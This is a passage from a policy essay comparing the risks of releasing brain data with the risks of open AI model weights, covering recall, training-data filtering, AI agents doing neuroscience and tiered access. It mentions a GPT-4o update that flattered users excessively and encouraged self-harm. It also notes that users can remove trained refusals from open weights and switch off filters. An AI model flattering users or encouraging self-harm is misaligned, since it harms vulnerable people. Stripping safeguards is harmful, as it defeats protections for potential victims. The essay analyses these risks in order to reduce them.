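AISI also found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders can use this gap to prepare.

The code of a new training method also runs immediately, but it produces nothing until someone pays to train a model with it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, an open model from 2023, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The code therefore mainly helps people who already train large models, and many of them could rewrite it from a description. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile.

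Today's fly simulations run on an ordinary computer, but they only imitate a fly. To use a fly's motion-detection circuit in a weapon, someone would have to isolate it, connect it to a camera and show that it worked better than existing vision software. A simulation that learned the way a mouse does would be much closer to open weights, for the reason Benson-Tilsen gave.

The mouse connectome would take the most work to use in machine learning. Researchers would have to fill in what the map leaves out, including the learning rule, then turn the rule into software and show that it beats current methods on a large model. Each of these steps could fail, and together they would probably take years.

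The delay would also make any harm hard to trace. If someone uses an open model to break into a company, investigators may find the model on a seized computer. But suppose an AI company invents a better training method in 2032, after its staff have read 50 papers based on a public brain map. Nobody could say how much the map had contributed, and the staff might not know themselves. People who published everything until something went wrong would therefore never get a warning. This is also why people have to calculate the effect of brain research on AI, as with the earlier estimate of 0.8 days, instead of observing it.

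### Recall, safeguards and the people harmed

No one can recall any of the four files once people have copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that for copies already downloaded of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

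Open weights go out of date as better models are released. On Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3, released only months earlier. A good map of a mouse's brain, by contrast, will be as accurate in 2040 as it is now, so the effects of a mistaken release of brain data last longer.

Developers can train a machine-learning model to refuse harmful requests, though Casper and colleagues explain that users can undo this with further training and can switch off any filter outside the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better in some fields. A connectome has no behaviour to restrict, so its owner can only leave parts out or keep the file on a server.

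Open weights have already been used to harm people. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A map of a mouse brain harms no person directly, though if it contributed to uncontrolled AI, the harm would fall on everyone. Human recordings can harm the volunteers through re-identification, even if no one builds an AI system or interprets how the brain works, so in this respect the risk from a psychiatric scan is as immediate as the risk from open weights.

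### A learning rule would spread as an idea

The difference between brain data and AI code would shrink if someone found a powerful learning rule in the data. Bostrom notes that knowledge of an algorithm is a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The rule might fit on one line, like the two candidate rules for a synapse discussed earlier. Researchers could explain it in a lecture or take it to their next job, and it would no longer matter who had access to the original recordings.

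Publishing a dataset is therefore a little like publishing a training method, but the data would take a long time to yield a method and are unlikely to yield one that works. Only a group with a lot of computing power could show that the method improved a large model, so the leading AI companies would be best placed to use it. That should reassure people who worry about terrorists, but not those who worry about these companies.

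### AI agents and the labour of interpretation

So far, the difficulty of interpreting brain data has helped protect it from misuse. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making that work easier. *NS-Copilot* (2026) divides jobs such as planning an analysis, writing the code and combining the results among several agents. A user supplies raw data and describes the task in ordinary language. The system handles EEG and electrode recordings of individual neurons, and it consistently beat strong competing systems in eight trials of each task.

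Language models are also good at identifying plausible neuroscience results. *BrainPilot* (2026), a project to automate brain research with agents, cites a 2024 study in which models and human experts chose between two versions of a paper's summary, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. Spotting a likely result is much easier than discovering a learning rule, but the models tested are now well out of date.

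A project described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* comes closer to what a brain map would require. The model built a simulated walking person from a public anatomical atlas of the human body with 296 skeletal parts and 402 muscle parts. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. When better rewards failed to improve the figure's arm movements, the model ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. After 167 assignments, the figure walked for 11.2 seconds. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the model found and corrected 36 errors in the calculation of how the shoulder muscles act on the joint.

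An agent has turned a static public map of a body into a working model. Doing the same with a brain would be much harder. Engineers already understand the mechanics of muscles and can see immediately when a simulated body falls over, but there is no equally simple sign that a simulated cortex is learning correctly.

Agents could still make a big difference if they help at every stage. Suppose that getting from a dataset to a better AI takes five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is

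0.5⁵ = 3%

If agents raise each chance to 80%, the total becomes

0.8⁵ = 33%

The percentages are made up, but they show how moderate improvements at each step of a chain combine into a large one. A laboratory that publishes data today should therefore consider what agents could do with them in five or ten years.

However, agents can't analyse measurements that nobody has made, so they strengthen the case for caution more for repeated recordings of learning than for connectomes. Agents can also search for new learning rules without brain data, by testing candidates on artificial networks. If that proves faster, better agents could make brain data less important to AI developers.

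Holders of brain data can't count on strong AI agents staying under the control of a few careful companies. AISI tested only hacking and cautions against applying its results to other skills. But if open models are about as far behind closed ones in neuroscience as in hacking, anyone who can download a dataset will soon have a capable agent to analyse it.

### Withholding part of a release

As a compromise, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but removed some of the training material that could teach the model hacking. According to Maier, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

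It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, and the model had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
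| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still very good at hacking. They did more to reduce marginal risk, since the model would have beaten DeepSeek's by 4.8 points without them but scored 4.7 points lower with them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so a whole industry could follow it while open models became increasingly dangerous.

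Filtering can work much better than this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but threw out many harmless documents. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science. It is less clear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

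Biologists have tried something similar. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of an American workshop, describes how the company EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM-3. The model stayed useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks involving viruses, including some that matter to vaccine developers.

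An equivalent cut to a brain dataset would remove whatever reveals most about how the brain learns. The best candidates are recordings during learning and molecular labels, the two kinds of data that called for caution on Byrnes's argument. Leaving these out would be more effective than Moonshot's cuts are for Kimi. Anyone can train an open model on hacking material from the internet, but to recover a measurement that only the laboratory holds, someone would have to repeat the experiment or infer the measurement from the published data. Inference might sometimes be easy. If a laboratory left out its estimates of synapse strength but published the microscope images, AI might be able to estimate the strengths again.

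Neuroscientists also have no equivalent of Moonshot's hacking test, so they couldn't tell whether a cut had worked. They could adapt the 2020 simulations, in which a program identified the learning rules of artificial networks, by giving the program a full and a trimmed version of each recording. With four possible rules, guessing would be right 25% of the time. If the program scored 80% on the full data and 30% on the trimmed data, the cut would have removed most of the information it needed to identify the rule. If it still scored 75%, the laboratory would be withholding data with almost no benefit. The test would be only a rough guide, since real brains may learn by rules that nobody has thought to simulate.

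Withholding these measurements would hinder people who study memory and dementia, because they need the same data. A laboratory could offer them the withheld part under controlled access. At the workshop, Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, recommended this kind of tiered system for biological AI, with open release for low-risk tools. She warned that small academic groups couldn't afford to run one without government money.

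Someone would also have to decide what belongs in the restricted tier. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described a safety review in which opinions varied widely. He found that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Nobody has yet shown that any brain dataset speeds up AI, so a similar review of brain data could easily remove far more than it should.

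A brain simulation would be easier to release partially. The laboratory could publish a version with fixed connections and use its own servers to run the version that learns. A training method is the hardest to release partially because its most valuable component is the idea.

The table compares all four releases on the same questions. It assumes a complete mouse connectome without recordings, and a simulation that, like the current fly models, doesn't learn.

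| Question | Mouse connectome | Runnable brain simulation | Code of a new training method | Open weights of a capable AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people use it at once? | Only for research; it needs interpretation before it yields a capability | Yes, to imitate the animal's circuits | Yes, if they train AI models | Yes |
| What does misuse require? | Probably years of expert work, which agents may shorten, then the cost of training an AI | Little computing, but skilled engineering to adapt a circuit | Little labour, but millions of dollars to train a large model | Little labour, and a few dozen AI chips or a rented service |
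| What could people do without it? | Study existing partial maps; a few groups could pay for their own | Build one from public wiring data | Use existing methods, or rewrite the code from a description | Use other open models, or closed ones under supervision |
| Can the owner recall it? | No, and it stays accurate for decades | No, unless it never left the owner's servers | No, and the idea outlasts the code | No, but newer models overtake it |
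| Can the owner build in safeguards? | Only by leaving parts out or limiting queries | Yes, by running it on a server | Hardly | Partly; filtering the training data can last, but users can remove refusals |
| Who could suffer? | Nobody directly; possibly everyone, if it speeds up unsafe AI | People targeted by a device that copies a circuit | Possibly everyone, if it speeds up unsafe AI | Victims of hacking and fake images now, and possibly everyone later |
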